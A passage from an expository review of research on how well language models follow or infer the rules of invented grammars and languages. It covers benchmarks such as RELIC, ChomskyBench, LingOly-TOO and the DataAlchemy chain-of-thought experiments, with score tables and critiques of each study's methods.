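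Petty and colleagues did not test whether the same models would do better if the prompt explained the table method or if they were made to continue working, so low effort could be the cause of the failures or a symptom of them. A model that has lost track of a derivation may stop early because further work would not help.

Research on other tasks has found the same pattern without settling the cause. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote more as puzzles got harder, then less around the point where their accuracy collapsed. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports a similar drop for some 2026 models on hard mathematics. In failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest level of problems and 73,900 on the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 31,300 to 19,900. Kimi K2.6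 did not follow the pattern, using slightly more tokens across all attempts on the hardest problems than on the easiest.

Generating more text does not always help, either. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that when the reasoning model R1-32B was forced to continue, its accuracy fell from 53.8% with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 48.2% with 12,000 to 16,000. "Quiet quitting" fairly describes how the output changed, but it also suggests that the model could do the task and chose not to, and RELIC provides no evidence of that.

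Petty and colleagues also tried to improve the two Gemma models by fine-tuning them on RELIC items with the right answers. Training on data from 100 grammars, repeated with five random seeds, did not change accuracy significantly. They take this as a sign that misunderstanding what the prompt asked for was not the models' main problem.

That seems reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence about whether training can teach recognition. The training answers were only yes or no, so the models didn't practise working through a derivation. Finlayson and colleagues got good results on RegSet from labels alone, but their expressions had at most six operations. For RELIC, Petty and colleagues suggest training on full derivations or exhaustive searches instead.

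### A known method applied to new grammars

A high score on RELIC may not be strong evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation, even though every grammar in it is new. Petty and colleagues point out that models may well have learned about context-free recognition and its standard solutions in training, in which case a high score would show only that they can "apply known solutions to novel instances of the task".

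In terms of the five kinds of novelty, RELIC has new rules but not necessarily a new procedure. Textbooks on formal languages and compilers explain the table method, and the RELIC prompt mentions that the grammar is in Chomsky normal form, which the method requires. A model could therefore pass without inventing the method, though it would still have the difficult task of finding the relevant rules among hundreds and keeping track of many partial results.

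The task may also be more familiar to newer models. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) describes software that generates an almost unlimited number of problems for training reasoning models, and parsing with context-free grammars is one of its main subjects. Training on these parsing problems would be very close to training on RELIC, though with other grammars.

Petty and colleagues offer one more argument that RELIC measures something general. For each model, they found the longest string length at which accuracy was reliably above the model's minimum, then compared that length with the model's scores on four other benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond test knowledge and reasoning, while IFEval and IFEvalCode test instruction following. Models that handled longer strings generally scored higher on all four.

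This is weak evidence that RELIC measures instruction following in particular. The comparison includes at most eight models, from a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to o3, and almost any two difficult tests would rank such different models similarly. A more informative comparison would use models of similar overall strength and test whether RELIC scores predict which of them follow instructions better.

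### Simulating machines in ChomskyBench

Every answer in RELIC is yes or no, so a guess is right half the time. Dong and colleagues avoided this in ChomskyBench, published in April 2026. Its 115 tasks range from regular languages to languages that need a Turing machine, and many require the model to simulate a machine step by step. In one task, the prompt lists the rules of a machine that recognises palindromes. The model has to work out how many steps the machine takes on abba, which state it ends in, and how many marks of two types it makes. An answer counts as correct only if every part is correct.

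Dong and colleagues tested 12 models, none of them from 2026. o3 scored highest, with 27.8%, followed by Qwen3-235B with 23.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 got 20.9%, GPT-5 got 20.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 18.3%. Many wrong answers were partly right, and o3 got 56.3% of the individual parts right.

They conclude that accuracy falls steadily as one moves up the Chomsky hierarchy, but their figures support this only loosely:

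| Class of language | o3 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | DeepSeek V3.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3 | 25.0 | 5.8 |
| Deterministic context-free | 20.7 | 6.9 | 18.3 |
| Other context-free | 28.6 | 19.0 | 21.9 |
| Context-sensitive | 25.0 | 21.4 | 9.1 |
| Needing a Turing machine | 21.7 | 21.7 | 9.5 |

"Deterministic" here means that a stack machine can recognise the language without having to choose between moves. GPT-5 did worst on this class, which should be the second easiest, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the regular languages. The classes have only 15 to 29 tasks each, so one task can change a score by more than three points.

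Some low scores may also come from unclear tasks. In the palindrome example, the prompt contains two different rules for the same state and symbol. Short comments next to the rules hint at when each applies, but the rules alone do not determine the number of steps, and the program that checks the answers uses extra context to choose between them. A model can therefore get the task wrong without breaking any stated rule.

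DeepSeek V3.1 solved 12.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. When it made 32 attempts at each task, at least one was correct on 39.1% of tasks, but its most common answer was correct on only 17.4%. Switching on the model's longer reasoning mode gave 13.9%. So the model could sometimes reach a right answer that it could not reach reliably or identify among its own attempts.

Dong and colleagues argue that the models understood the tasks but failed to carry them out, much as Petty and colleagues found that models could outline a sound method without completing it. Dong's team had DeepSeek V3.1 grade wrong answers from seven models on a scale from 1 to 5. Each model scored lower on average for applying the machine's rules (2.96 to 3.98) than for understanding the terminology (3.65 to 4.38). The differences are modest, though, and DeepSeek V3.1 had solved only an eighth of the tasks itself.

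Conventional programs solved the same tasks in under a millisecond. A model that can write and run code could in principle solve ChomskyBench and RELIC with such programs, but the tests would then measure how well it chooses and programs a method rather than how reliably it follows hundreds of rules itself.

### Translating from a written grammar

A model can also use stated rules to produce strings. Researchers have tested this by giving models a grammar book for a language with very little written text and asking for translations. But grammar books contain translated examples, and earlier work had suggested that models learn from these and hardly at all from the explanations. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the examples.

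The researchers made new languages by encoding French and Latin. The code replaces each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, and in half of the French items it also reverses the order. Each of the 1,400 test items has its own code, so a model cannot learn the vocabulary from other items. The words look unfamiliar, but the grammar is regular and the researchers know the right answer to each item.

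In one example, the dictionary gives *jeugzorc* for "horse", which is a disguised form of the French *cheval*. The plural of *cheval* is *chevaux*, so the correct plural is *jeugzorvàt*. A model that just adds the usual plural ending produces *jeugzorcçà*, which corresponds to the incorrect *chevals*. To get the plural right, the model has to apply the grammar book's rule for nouns that end like this one.

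Marmonier and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini in December 2024. Every prompt included the dictionary entries for the words in question, and some added either passages from the grammar book or only the translated examples from those passages. These are the scores for translating from English when the model could write a chain of thought:

| What the translation involves | Dictionary only (%) | With examples (%) | With grammar (%) | With grammar, after fine-tuning (%) |
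|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 0 | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Masculine plural nouns with adjectives | 0 | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| Feminine plural nouns with adjectives | 0 | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| Verb forms | 0 | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Phrases like "the crosses that we chose" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Sentences based on Latin (average of four types) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The explanations helped with simple plurals, raising accuracy from 15% with examples alone to 66%. But accuracy fell steeply when a translation required several rules at once. The dictionary lists only the masculine form of adjectives, so a feminine adjective needs one more change than a masculine one, and this reduced accuracy from 31% to 3%.

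Translating into English was easier because the model did not have to build the unfamiliar forms. The average over all types was 32.4% with the grammar, 22.8% with examples and 2.4% with the dictionary alone.

Marmonier and colleagues fine-tuned the model on French-based languages with new codes, together with worked chains of thought. This greatly raised scores on French-based test items but not on Latin-based ones. In the other direction, into English, the average on Latin-based items fell from 10.25% to 1.33%. The model had become much better at applying French grammar whatever the code, but had not learned to follow grammar books in general.

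The researchers also measured performance after each stage of training, and the results support the same conclusion. On phrases like "the gray tires that we chose", the model scored 9% after six stages and 82% after the seventh, which taught that construction. In RELIC, the Gemma models learned nothing measurable from answers alone, so worked steps may be better training material, but the models and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

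*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) comes closer to RELIC, because it gives the model only formal rules and a sentence. Each rule has two right-hand sides, one for each language. For instance, the rule VP -> ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩ puts a verb before its object in the first language, as in English, and after it in the second, as in Japanese. The words are randomly invented, the grammars have from 25 to almost 10,000 rules, and the sentences have 3 to 50 words.

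In these results, published in April 2026, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, so they could translate from stated rules without example translations. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew, and somewhat less sharply as the sentences got longer. This pattern resembles the one on RELIC, although a translator only has to find one derivation of a sentence known to be valid, and never has to show that none exists.

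GPT-5 seems to have had more trouble finding the right entries in a long list than rearranging the sentence. Changing the word order of the target language made almost no difference. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word.

GPT-5 did best when the target language used Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse again with Hebrew. With Hebrew vowel marks it scored 0% at every grammar size and sentence length, although the grammatical rules were the same. Petty, Goe and Linzen attribute this to trouble writing unfamiliar sequences of characters. Strict scoring may also have contributed, because a computer can store the same marked letter in more than one way, and an exact comparison would treat the versions as different.

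## Inferring the rules of an unseen language from examples

RELIC and ChomskyBench put the rules in the prompt, so a model only has to apply them. Other tests give the model only examples, and it must infer the rules, which makes the task harder and the scores harder to interpret. A model can get many answers right without finding the rule, and a wrong answer could come from inferring the wrong rule or misapplying the right one.

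### Languages from random machines

Gupta and colleagues use some of the smallest languages whose rules are not trivial to infer. Each language is defined by a machine with three states that reads strings of a's, b's and c's. A program picks the next state at random for each combination of state and symbol, and it marks each state as accepting or rejecting. A string belongs to the language if the machine finishes in an accepting state. With only two states, one accepting and one rejecting, knowing whether the string so far is valid would reveal the machine's state, so at least three are needed to leave any uncertainty about it.

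One of these machines does addition. The letters a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2. The machine's state is the remainder when the running total is divided by 3, and the machine accepts a string if the final remainder is 0. So bc and bbb are valid, since both add up to 3, but bb is not, since it adds up to 2.

Gupta and colleagues set two tasks. In the completion task, the model has to finish a string after seeing 30 valid ones. With the addition machine, abcab has a total of 4, so adding c would make it valid. In the labelling task, the model sees a single string of 30 symbols. After each symbol comes a 1 if the string up to that point is valid and a 0 if it is not, and the model has to supply the last label. Here is a shorter example for the addition machine:

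```
symbol      b  b  b  c  a  b  b  c  c  c  b
remainder   1  2  0  2  2  0  1  0  2  1  2
label       0  0  1  0  0  1  0  1  0  0  ?
```

The model sees the symbols and labels but not the remainders. Anyone who has found the rule can ignore everything up to the last label of 1, because a 1 means the remainder is 0. The symbols after it are c, c and b, which add up to 5 and leave a remainder of 2, so the missing label is 0.

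For comparison, Gupta and colleagues wrote simple programs called n-grams, which predict the next character from what followed the same last few characters earlier. A 6-gram uses the last five characters of the combined sequence, which here are c0c0b. If those have not occurred before, it uses the last four, then the last three, and so on. Here it gets down to 0b, which was followed once by 0 and twice by 1, so it wrongly predicts 1.

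An n-gram model keeps no running total, so it cannot learn this rule. It can still learn that an *a* never changes the label and that a *b* or *c* straight after a label of 1 always gives a 0, which together settle five ninths of all cases. Many random machines are much easier, such as one where every string that ends in *a* is valid.

### Scores below the baseline

Gupta and colleagues tested 25 models, the newest being GPT-5 from August 2025. They used two plain prompts, one asking for an immediate answer and one asking the model to reason step by step, and counted the better score. Neither prompt mentions machines or states.

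| Method or model | Completion (%) | Labelling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search of all three-state machines | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| o3-mini | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Random completion, or always the same label | 53.3 | 68.9 |

No model matched the 4-gram on either task. GPT-5 scored 83.6% on labelling, but this isn't good evidence that it had usually found the rule, because always giving the more common label scores 68.9% and counting short patterns scores over 90%. A model that scores lower than the 4-gram has failed to use information that a few lines of code can extract from the same examples. The shortfall therefore can't be explained by too few examples, or by a failure to track hidden states, since the n-grams don't track them either.

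In Gupta and colleagues' tests with other prompts, GPT-5 could infer the rule when the prompt indicated what kind of rule to look for. It scored 96.7% on labelling, about the same as exhaustive search, when the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the labels. It did equally well when the prompt described a house with three rooms, portals between them, and red or green walls. These results make it hard to accept without qualification Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that language models have learned particular languages but "not a general theory of language".

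On the completion task, the house-story hint raised GPT-5's score from 77.9% to 87.5%, but the hint explaining the machines lowered it to 66.0%. These figures come from only 30 machines, so each could be off by several points. The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the exhaustive search has the number of states built in, which the plain prompts withhold, and Gupta and colleagues wrote the n-grams for exactly this format.

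The transformer design does not prevent a model from inferring the rules of a new language. Akyürek and colleagues trained small transformers on many random regular languages, and these models inferred new ones better than n-grams did. More examples also helped an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Given up to 600 instead of 30, it roughly matched the 6-gram on labelling but never beat the best n-gram.

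Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning on the addition machine gives some idea of what went wrong. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,000 items with the house story and looked closely at 60 of the responses. The model often noticed that *a* changes nothing and that *b* and *c* turn a 1 into a 0. It never recognised the rule as addition. "Mod" appeared in none of the 1,000 responses, and "sum" appeared only inside the word "assuming". The simple patterns it noticed settle five ninths of cases, and on these Claude scored 93.5% and the 6-gram 97.3%. On the rest, Claude scored 43.8%, worse than tossing a coin, and the 6-gram scored 60.7%.

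The models' errors in inferring rules did not come from misreading the strings. Gupta and colleagues also gave the models a stated pattern, ab followed by one or more copies of abc, and asked whether each of 100 strings fitted it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-5 got all 100 right.

### Linguistics puzzles in altered spelling

Random machines produce unfamiliar but very simple languages. Puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, have richer rules. A typical puzzle gives phrases in a little-known language with their translations, and contestants work out enough of the grammar to translate new phrases. But a model may already know some of the language. GPT-4o translated "A doctor went to Wales" correctly into Welsh even without the puzzle data in the prompt.

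*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by changing the spelling in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. It removes the names of the languages and swaps letters to make up to six versions of each problem. The swaps have to preserve whatever the solution depends on. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız. The vowels form four pairs (e and i, o and u, ö and ü, a and ı), and the suffix takes its vowel from the same pair as the last vowel of the word it is added to. The swaps can exchange whole pairs but must not break them up.

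One alteration of this type replaces vowels in pairs, so that e and i become o and u, o and u become a and ı, a and ı become ö and ü, and ö and ü become e and i. Among the consonants, v becomes b, s becomes g, t becomes m and z becomes l.

| Meaning | Turkish | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|
| house, without a house | ev, evsiz | ob, obgul |
| salt, without salt | tuz, tuzsuz | mıl, mılgıl |
| milk, without milk | süt, sütsüz | gim, gimgil |
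| horse, without a horse | at, atsız | öm, ömgül |

The altered words no longer look like Turkish, but they still follow the same pattern. The suffix is now -gul, -gıl, -gil or -gül, and its vowel belongs to the same pair as the vowel before it. If each vowel had changed independently, the puzzle would have been much harder and perhaps impossible.

Experts in olympiad puzzles wrote separate rules for swapping letters in each puzzle. In a Somali puzzle, a t at the start of a verb ending turns into d after q, c, x or an apostrophe, so those four may be swapped only with one another. The experts also kept loanwords that solvers can use as clues, such as *bòkòsè* for "box" in a Taa puzzle. The benchmark's first version, *LingOly-TOO* (2025), describes the altered puzzles as outside the distribution of models' training data, though only the spelling is clearly new.

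The best score fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48% on the altered ones. GPT-5 scored the 48%, with 81% on the easiest level and 31% on the hardest. Only exact matches counted as correct. Longer reasoning helped a good deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with its reasoning mode on and 30% with it off.

Several results suggest that knowledge of the real languages had been raising the scores:

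- With the puzzle data removed, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the altered ones.
- The drop was very large for some widely spoken languages, at 59 percentage points for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 for the Italian one. On the two hardest levels, it tended to grow with the number of speakers.
- Scores also fell on five problems from 2025 that nobody had yet put online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 25% to 20% and GPT-4o from 16% to 9%, so the models can't just have been recalling published answers.

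GPT-5 was also inconsistent between versions of a problem that need the same reasoning. Its score falls from 48% to 29% when only the version it did worst on is counted for each question. Some of this drop would occur even if its mistakes were random, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average.

### Does altered spelling just make the text harder to read?

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser divides it into tokens and tends to keep common sequences of letters together. Turkish words in their normal spelling may split into useful pieces, such as a stem and a suffix, while the altered words may split in awkward places. Lower scores on the altered words could then result from the way the words are split rather than the loss of helpful knowledge.

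Khouja and colleagues checked this with Aya 23, a multilingual model with 35 billion parameters. They split the words of the puzzle language into letters, either by putting dashes between the letters or by making each letter a separate token.

| How the model reads the puzzle language | Original spelling (%) | Altered spelling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1 | 4.5 |
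| One token per letter | 5.3 | 3.5 |

Separating the letters did not raise the scores on altered problems, so Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop. This check is weak because it covers only one model, which could hardly do the puzzles, and because separated letters are themselves an unusual input and led to about nine times as many unusable answers. Gupta and colleagues ran into the same problem when they put commas between symbols to make the tokens uniform. The commas lowered completion scores for every model that could do the task in that format.

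Aya's results can even support the objection. Altered spelling lowered its score by 3.7 points with normal tokens and by only 0.6 with dashes, as one would expect if awkward tokens had caused much of the original difference. But dashes also make familiar words harder to recognise, so the smaller drop fits the explanation based on knowledge too.

Khouja and colleagues also tested people, who have no tokeniser. They gave each of 172 English speakers one of six easy problems, in either the original or the altered spelling. None of the participants should have known the languages, but those given the altered spelling scored about 6 percentage points lower, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On the same problems, the models' average fell from 45% to 37%, and reasoning models lost about as much as people did. Strange-looking words may make a puzzle harder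 for any solver, so lost knowledge may not explain all of the 11-point drop in the best score.

### Medal-level scores in 2026

The closest evidence about 2026 models comes from puzzles in ordinary spelling. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of that year's International Linguistics Olympiad before the problems were published. Olympiad jury members marked the best systems by the same standards as the human contestants. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, above the 70.0 needed for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. A year earlier, the blogger yongzx tested GPT-5 Pro on the 2025 problems and concluded that it could not win gold (*Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, 2025).

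These scores are not comparable with the 48% on LingOly-TOO, because the problems and the marking differ. Prior knowledge of the languages seems to have mattered little. When Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and all background information, Claude Opus 4.8's automatic score fell from 60.1 to 57.2, well within the margin of error. Only Yélî Dnye showed a clear average drop across models, and its name gives away part of an answer, since *dnye* means "language". The models could still have recognised some words, because the problems kept the original spelling, but very little text in any of the five languages is available online.

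GPT-5's scores on LingOly-TOO are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can now infer from examples. But the 2026 results come from only five problems, and the open models did much worse than Claude Opus 4.8.

### Fine-tuning against examples in the prompt

All of these tests use in-context learning, in which the examples are in the prompt and the model does not change. A model can also learn from the same examples through fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on invented context-free languages, using 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

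The study used two grammars, each with three different sets of symbols, to make six languages. Every rule has a probability, so the grammar also determines how often each string appears. Both methods used the same example strings, up to 1,024 of them, and no instructions. For in-context learning, the number of examples also depended on how much text the model could take in.

To test a model, Ghosh and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to new valid strings and to near misses, which they made by adding, removing or replacing one symbol. The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen valid string a higher probability than a randomly chosen near miss, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Measuring only the probability of valid strings would not have been enough, because the probability of near misses also rises as the model learns.

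After fine-tuning on enough strings, for instance 512, every model scored above 0.99. Scores from in-context learning varied far more. With up to 32 examples, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Larger or newer models were not always better, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral outscored the 12-billion-parameter one. With equal numbers of examples, most models scored higher after fine-tuning, and in-context learning came close in only a few. A model that scores low when given examples in a prompt may therefore still learn the language well through training.

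Ghosh and colleagues also report a tie "out of distribution", by which they mean that they taught the models one language and tested them on others, made by changing between one and five rules of the grammar. Both methods did well only on the closest of these languages. This hardly shows a failure to infer rules, because the examples contained no trace of the changes, and nothing would lead a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly to favour strings that follow a different one.

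Their experiments with different symbols help answer the question about altered spelling. Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar affected in-context learning more than changing the grammar did, and results were worst with tokens the model had barely seen in pretraining. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of symbols. Nobody speaks these languages, so the models cannot have done worse because they lost vocabulary they knew. Unfamiliar tokens alone can evidently make it harder to infer rules from a prompt, at least for models of this size, and some of the drop on LingOly-TOO may have the same cause.

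### Separating inference from application

Tests with examples measure a model's ability to choose among the many rules that could fit the data, which RELIC does not test. Models need that ability whenever nobody has written the rules down. Choosing the rule can account for much of the difficulty, as a single hint about the kind of rule raised GPT-5's labelling performance to the level of exhaustive search.

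But answers also become weaker evidence about whether a model follows rules. The 6-gram model labelled 93.5% of the strings correctly without having any rule of the right kind. Because examples don't fully determine the rules, even the exhaustive search mislabelled 3.6% of the strings.

Experimenters can partly separate finding a rule from applying it by supplying the rule or the method of finding it. When Khouja and colleagues added an expert's solution steps to the prompts for two altered puzzles, the average score of four models rose from 66% to 76%. So some of the errors came from failing to find the right analysis, but about a quarter of the answers were still wrong even with the steps supplied.

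Another way is to ask for the rule as well as the answers, as the International Linguistics Olympiad does. Its jury found that people tended to give one compact analysis of all the data, while models more often explained each part of a problem separately, sometimes with contradictory rules. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini 3.6 Flash justified its early answers with a wrong theory about how colour words relate to the names of objects. When asked directly in a later part how the colour words are formed, it gave the correct explanation. Each part had its own prompt, which encouraged such contradictions, but a score based only on final answers would not have shown them.

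## The DataAlchemy experiments, in which small models fail outside their training data

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small models from scratch using only letter codes, so they knew exactly which parts of each test were new to the models. They call their system for generating the codes and training the models DataAlchemy. Their paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, first appeared in August 2025, and a revised version appeared in the *Findings of ACL 2026* in July 2026.

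Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model's chain of thought mostly imitates sequences of steps from its training data. If so, accuracy should fall as test questions become less like the training questions in operations, length or format. Accuracy did fall, often to zero, and they conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. That conclusion is much broader than the experiments can support, mainly because the models saw so few combinations of operations in training.

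### Two operations on four letters

Most of the experiments use strings of four letters and two operations. *ROT13* moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. *Turn* moves the first letter to the end. Each question consists of a string and one tag for each operation, in the order in which the model should carry them out. The model writes the string that results from the first operation, copies the remaining tag, and then writes the answer:

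```
question   HOME   ROT13, turn
step       UBZR   turn
answer     BZRU
```

Here ROT13 changes H to U, O to B, M to Z and E to R, and the turn operation then moves the U to the end. The main score is full-chain exact match, the share of responses in which every symbol of both the step and the answer is correct.

Two operations make four possible pairs:

| Pair | Step for HOME | Answer | Overall effect |
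|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13, ROT13 | UBZR | HOME | None |
| ROT13, turn | UBZR | BZRU | New letters, moved one place |
| turn, ROT13 | OMEH | BZRU | New letters, moved one place |
| turn, turn | OMEH | MEHO | Same letters, moved two places |

Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original string. The two mixed pairs give the same result as each other, since changing the letters before or after moving them makes no difference. The four pairs therefore have only three different effects.

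### New combinations and unseen operations

Zhao and colleagues trained models on some of the pairs and tested them on others. The table gives an example of each type of test. Edit distance measures how much of a response would have to change to make it right, on a scale from 0 (a perfect response) to 1.

| Type of test | Training pairs | Test pair | Exact match (%) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
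| Same pair | ROT13, ROT13 | ROT13, ROT13 | 100.00 | 0 |
| New combination | All except turn, turn | turn, turn | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| One unseen operation | ROT13, ROT13 | ROT13, turn | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Only unseen operations | ROT13, ROT13 | turn, turn | 0.00 | 0.30 |

We can learn very little about reasoning from the bottom two rows. A model trained only on ROT13 has never seen the tag for turn, and the question doesn't explain it. The model can't read the new rules in these tests or infer them from examples, so a person in the same position would fail too.

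Training on a single pair also means that a model can ignore the tags and still get every training question right, since the tags are always the same. One model that had trained only on "ROT13, turn" had to apply ROT13 twice to HUSP. It got the first step right, writing UHFC, but then wrote the tag for turn and answered HFCU, carrying out the only pair in its training.

The new combination is a much better test, because the model has seen both operations, each in both first and second place. The model still failed almost every time. The edit distance of 0.13 shows that most of each response was right, so exact match overstates the failure, but the answers themselves were nearly all wrong.

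Zhao and colleagues later added a third operation whose order does matter when it is combined with turn. Models trained on three of the four pairs that can be made from turn and this operation got less than 10% of full chains right on the fourth. Models trained on the two operations in one order got nothing right when the order was reversed.

### Right steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

Scoring the steps and the answers separately reveals an odd pattern:

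| Training pairs | Test pair | Right steps (%) | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except turn, turn | turn, turn | 100 | 0.01 |
| All except ROT13, ROT13 | ROT13, ROT13 | 100 | 0.01 |
| ROT13, turn | turn, ROT13 | 0 | 100 |
| turn, ROT13 | ROT13, turn | 0 | 100 |

In the first two rows, the model applies the first operation correctly and copies the right tag for the second, but then applies the other operation instead. One model had to apply ROT13 twice to AAAD. It correctly wrote NNNQ and the tag for ROT13, but then applied the other operation, turn, and answered NNQN instead of AAAD.

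The 0.01% of right answers seem to be coincidence. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the model got "turn, turn" right on the string ANAN. The first turn gives NANA. The model then wrongly applies ROT13 instead of a second turn, but either one changes NANA into ANAN. The same happens with any string whose letters alternate between two that are 13 places apart, such as BOBO or CPCP. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 strings of four letters, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%. If the test used all strings about equally often, coincidence can account for the whole score.

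In the last two rows, the model again carries out a pair it knows. Given HOME and the tags "ROT13, turn", a model trained only on "turn, ROT13" turns the string first and writes OMEH. That intermediate string is wrong, but applying ROT13 to it gives BZRU, the right answer. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call two sequences of operations equivalent if they have the same overall effect, and argue that a combination is truly out of distribution only if it is not equivalent to any training combination. By that definition, "ROT13, turn" is not out of distribution for a model trained on "turn, ROT13", at least if only the answer counts.

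Zhao and colleagues take both kinds of mismatch as signs that the written steps do not reflect real reasoning. But when the model writes OMEH and then BZRU, its answer follows from its step, so the chain correctly solves a slightly different question. The output contradicts itself only when a model copies one tag and carries out the other operation.

The DataAlchemy paper also gives an example from a pretrained model. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, a Gemini model wrote that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same question easily. One such error is weak evidence about chains of thought in general, but other researchers share the broader concern. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says in Quanta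 Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that a model's written reasoning does not necessarily match what happens inside the model.

### Other lengths, letters and formats

Models trained only on strings of four letters got 100% of new questions right at that length and 0% at lengths of two, three, five and six. Their output still tended to be four letters long. For example, applying "ROT13, turn" to IGLLQ should give VTYYD as the intermediate step and TYYDV as the answer, but the model wrote TYY and TYYV.

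Every training question had the same length, so nothing in the data indicated that length could vary. Zhao and colleagues had padded each example with blank symbols to a fixed length. When they instead joined examples together and cut the text into segments, the training text covered a wider range of lengths, and the models did better on lengths they had not been trained on. At least part of the failure therefore came from the uniformity of the training data.

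The number of operations had a similar effect. A model trained on questions with two operations was asked to apply ROT13 once to AABD. It wrote the correct answer, NNOQ, as part of a longer step, but then applied ROT13 again and answered AABD. Adding one-operation questions to the training data improved accuracy on those questions but lowered it on two-operation questions, because the total amount of data stayed the same.

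Unfamiliar letters were just as difficult. Models trained on the letters A to M scored 0% on strings made from N to Z. When asked to turn NNNQ and then apply ROT13, one model wrote AACE as the intermediate step, using only letters from its training strings. Failing at ROT13 is understandable, because a model that has learned what A becomes can't work out what N becomes unless it has also learned the order of the alphabet. Turn works the same way for any letters, but a network trained from scratch has to learn how to represent each letter, and N to Z had never appeared in these models' training questions.

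The models also scored 0% on new arrangements of familiar letters, such as BCDA after training on ABCD. This failure is harder to explain away, although some letters may have been in positions they had never occupied in training.

Zhao and colleagues tested changes of format by inserting, deleting or replacing between 5% and 30% of the symbols in the questions. Accuracy fell steadily as more symbols were changed. Insertions reduced it most, and changes to the letters or the tags reduced it more than changes elsewhere.

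Some of these changes altered the question as well as its format. Deleting a letter leaves a string of three letters, and deleting a tag leaves only one operation. In one example, the prompt was AAAT with a single ROT13 tag, because one of the usual two tags had been deleted. The expected answer was NNNG, the result of applying ROT13 once, but the model produced five letters. Deletion is therefore another test of length, and a model that coped with noise but not with new lengths would fail it.

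### How little new data it takes

Fine-tuning easily repaired the failures on unseen operations. Accuracy rose quickly when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that included questions with those operations, and a share of 0.015% was enough for a large improvement. Larger models needed fewer new examples to reach nearly perfect scores.

They describe fine-tuning as a patch, because it only adds one more pattern to the model's training distribution and leaves the model just as likely to fail on the next one. That description fits the results for unfamiliar arrangements of letters, where fine-tuning helped when the new examples were close to the test strings, but not when three of the four letters would have had to change to match.

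For the operations, another plausible explanation is that a model that has never seen the tag for "turn" simply lacks a piece of information, which a few examples supply. If the fine-tuning data had contained one question for every four-letter string, 0.015% of it would have been about 70 questions. A model that learns from 70 examples how to treat hundreds of thousands of strings has generalised quite well, though only to new instances. Similarly, in the SCAN experiments, training on a few longer commands with "jump" greatly improved accuracy on the rest.

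Fine-tuning did not always make the reasoning chains coherent. When a model was fine-tuned on unfamiliar strings, the accuracy of its answers and its steps rose at different rates, so it could learn to give the right answer before it learned to write the right step.

### What the error bound proves

Zhao and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem that limits how large the error on test questions can be. In its latest form, it is

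```
test error  ≤  training error  +  2B·Δ  +  B·√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )
```

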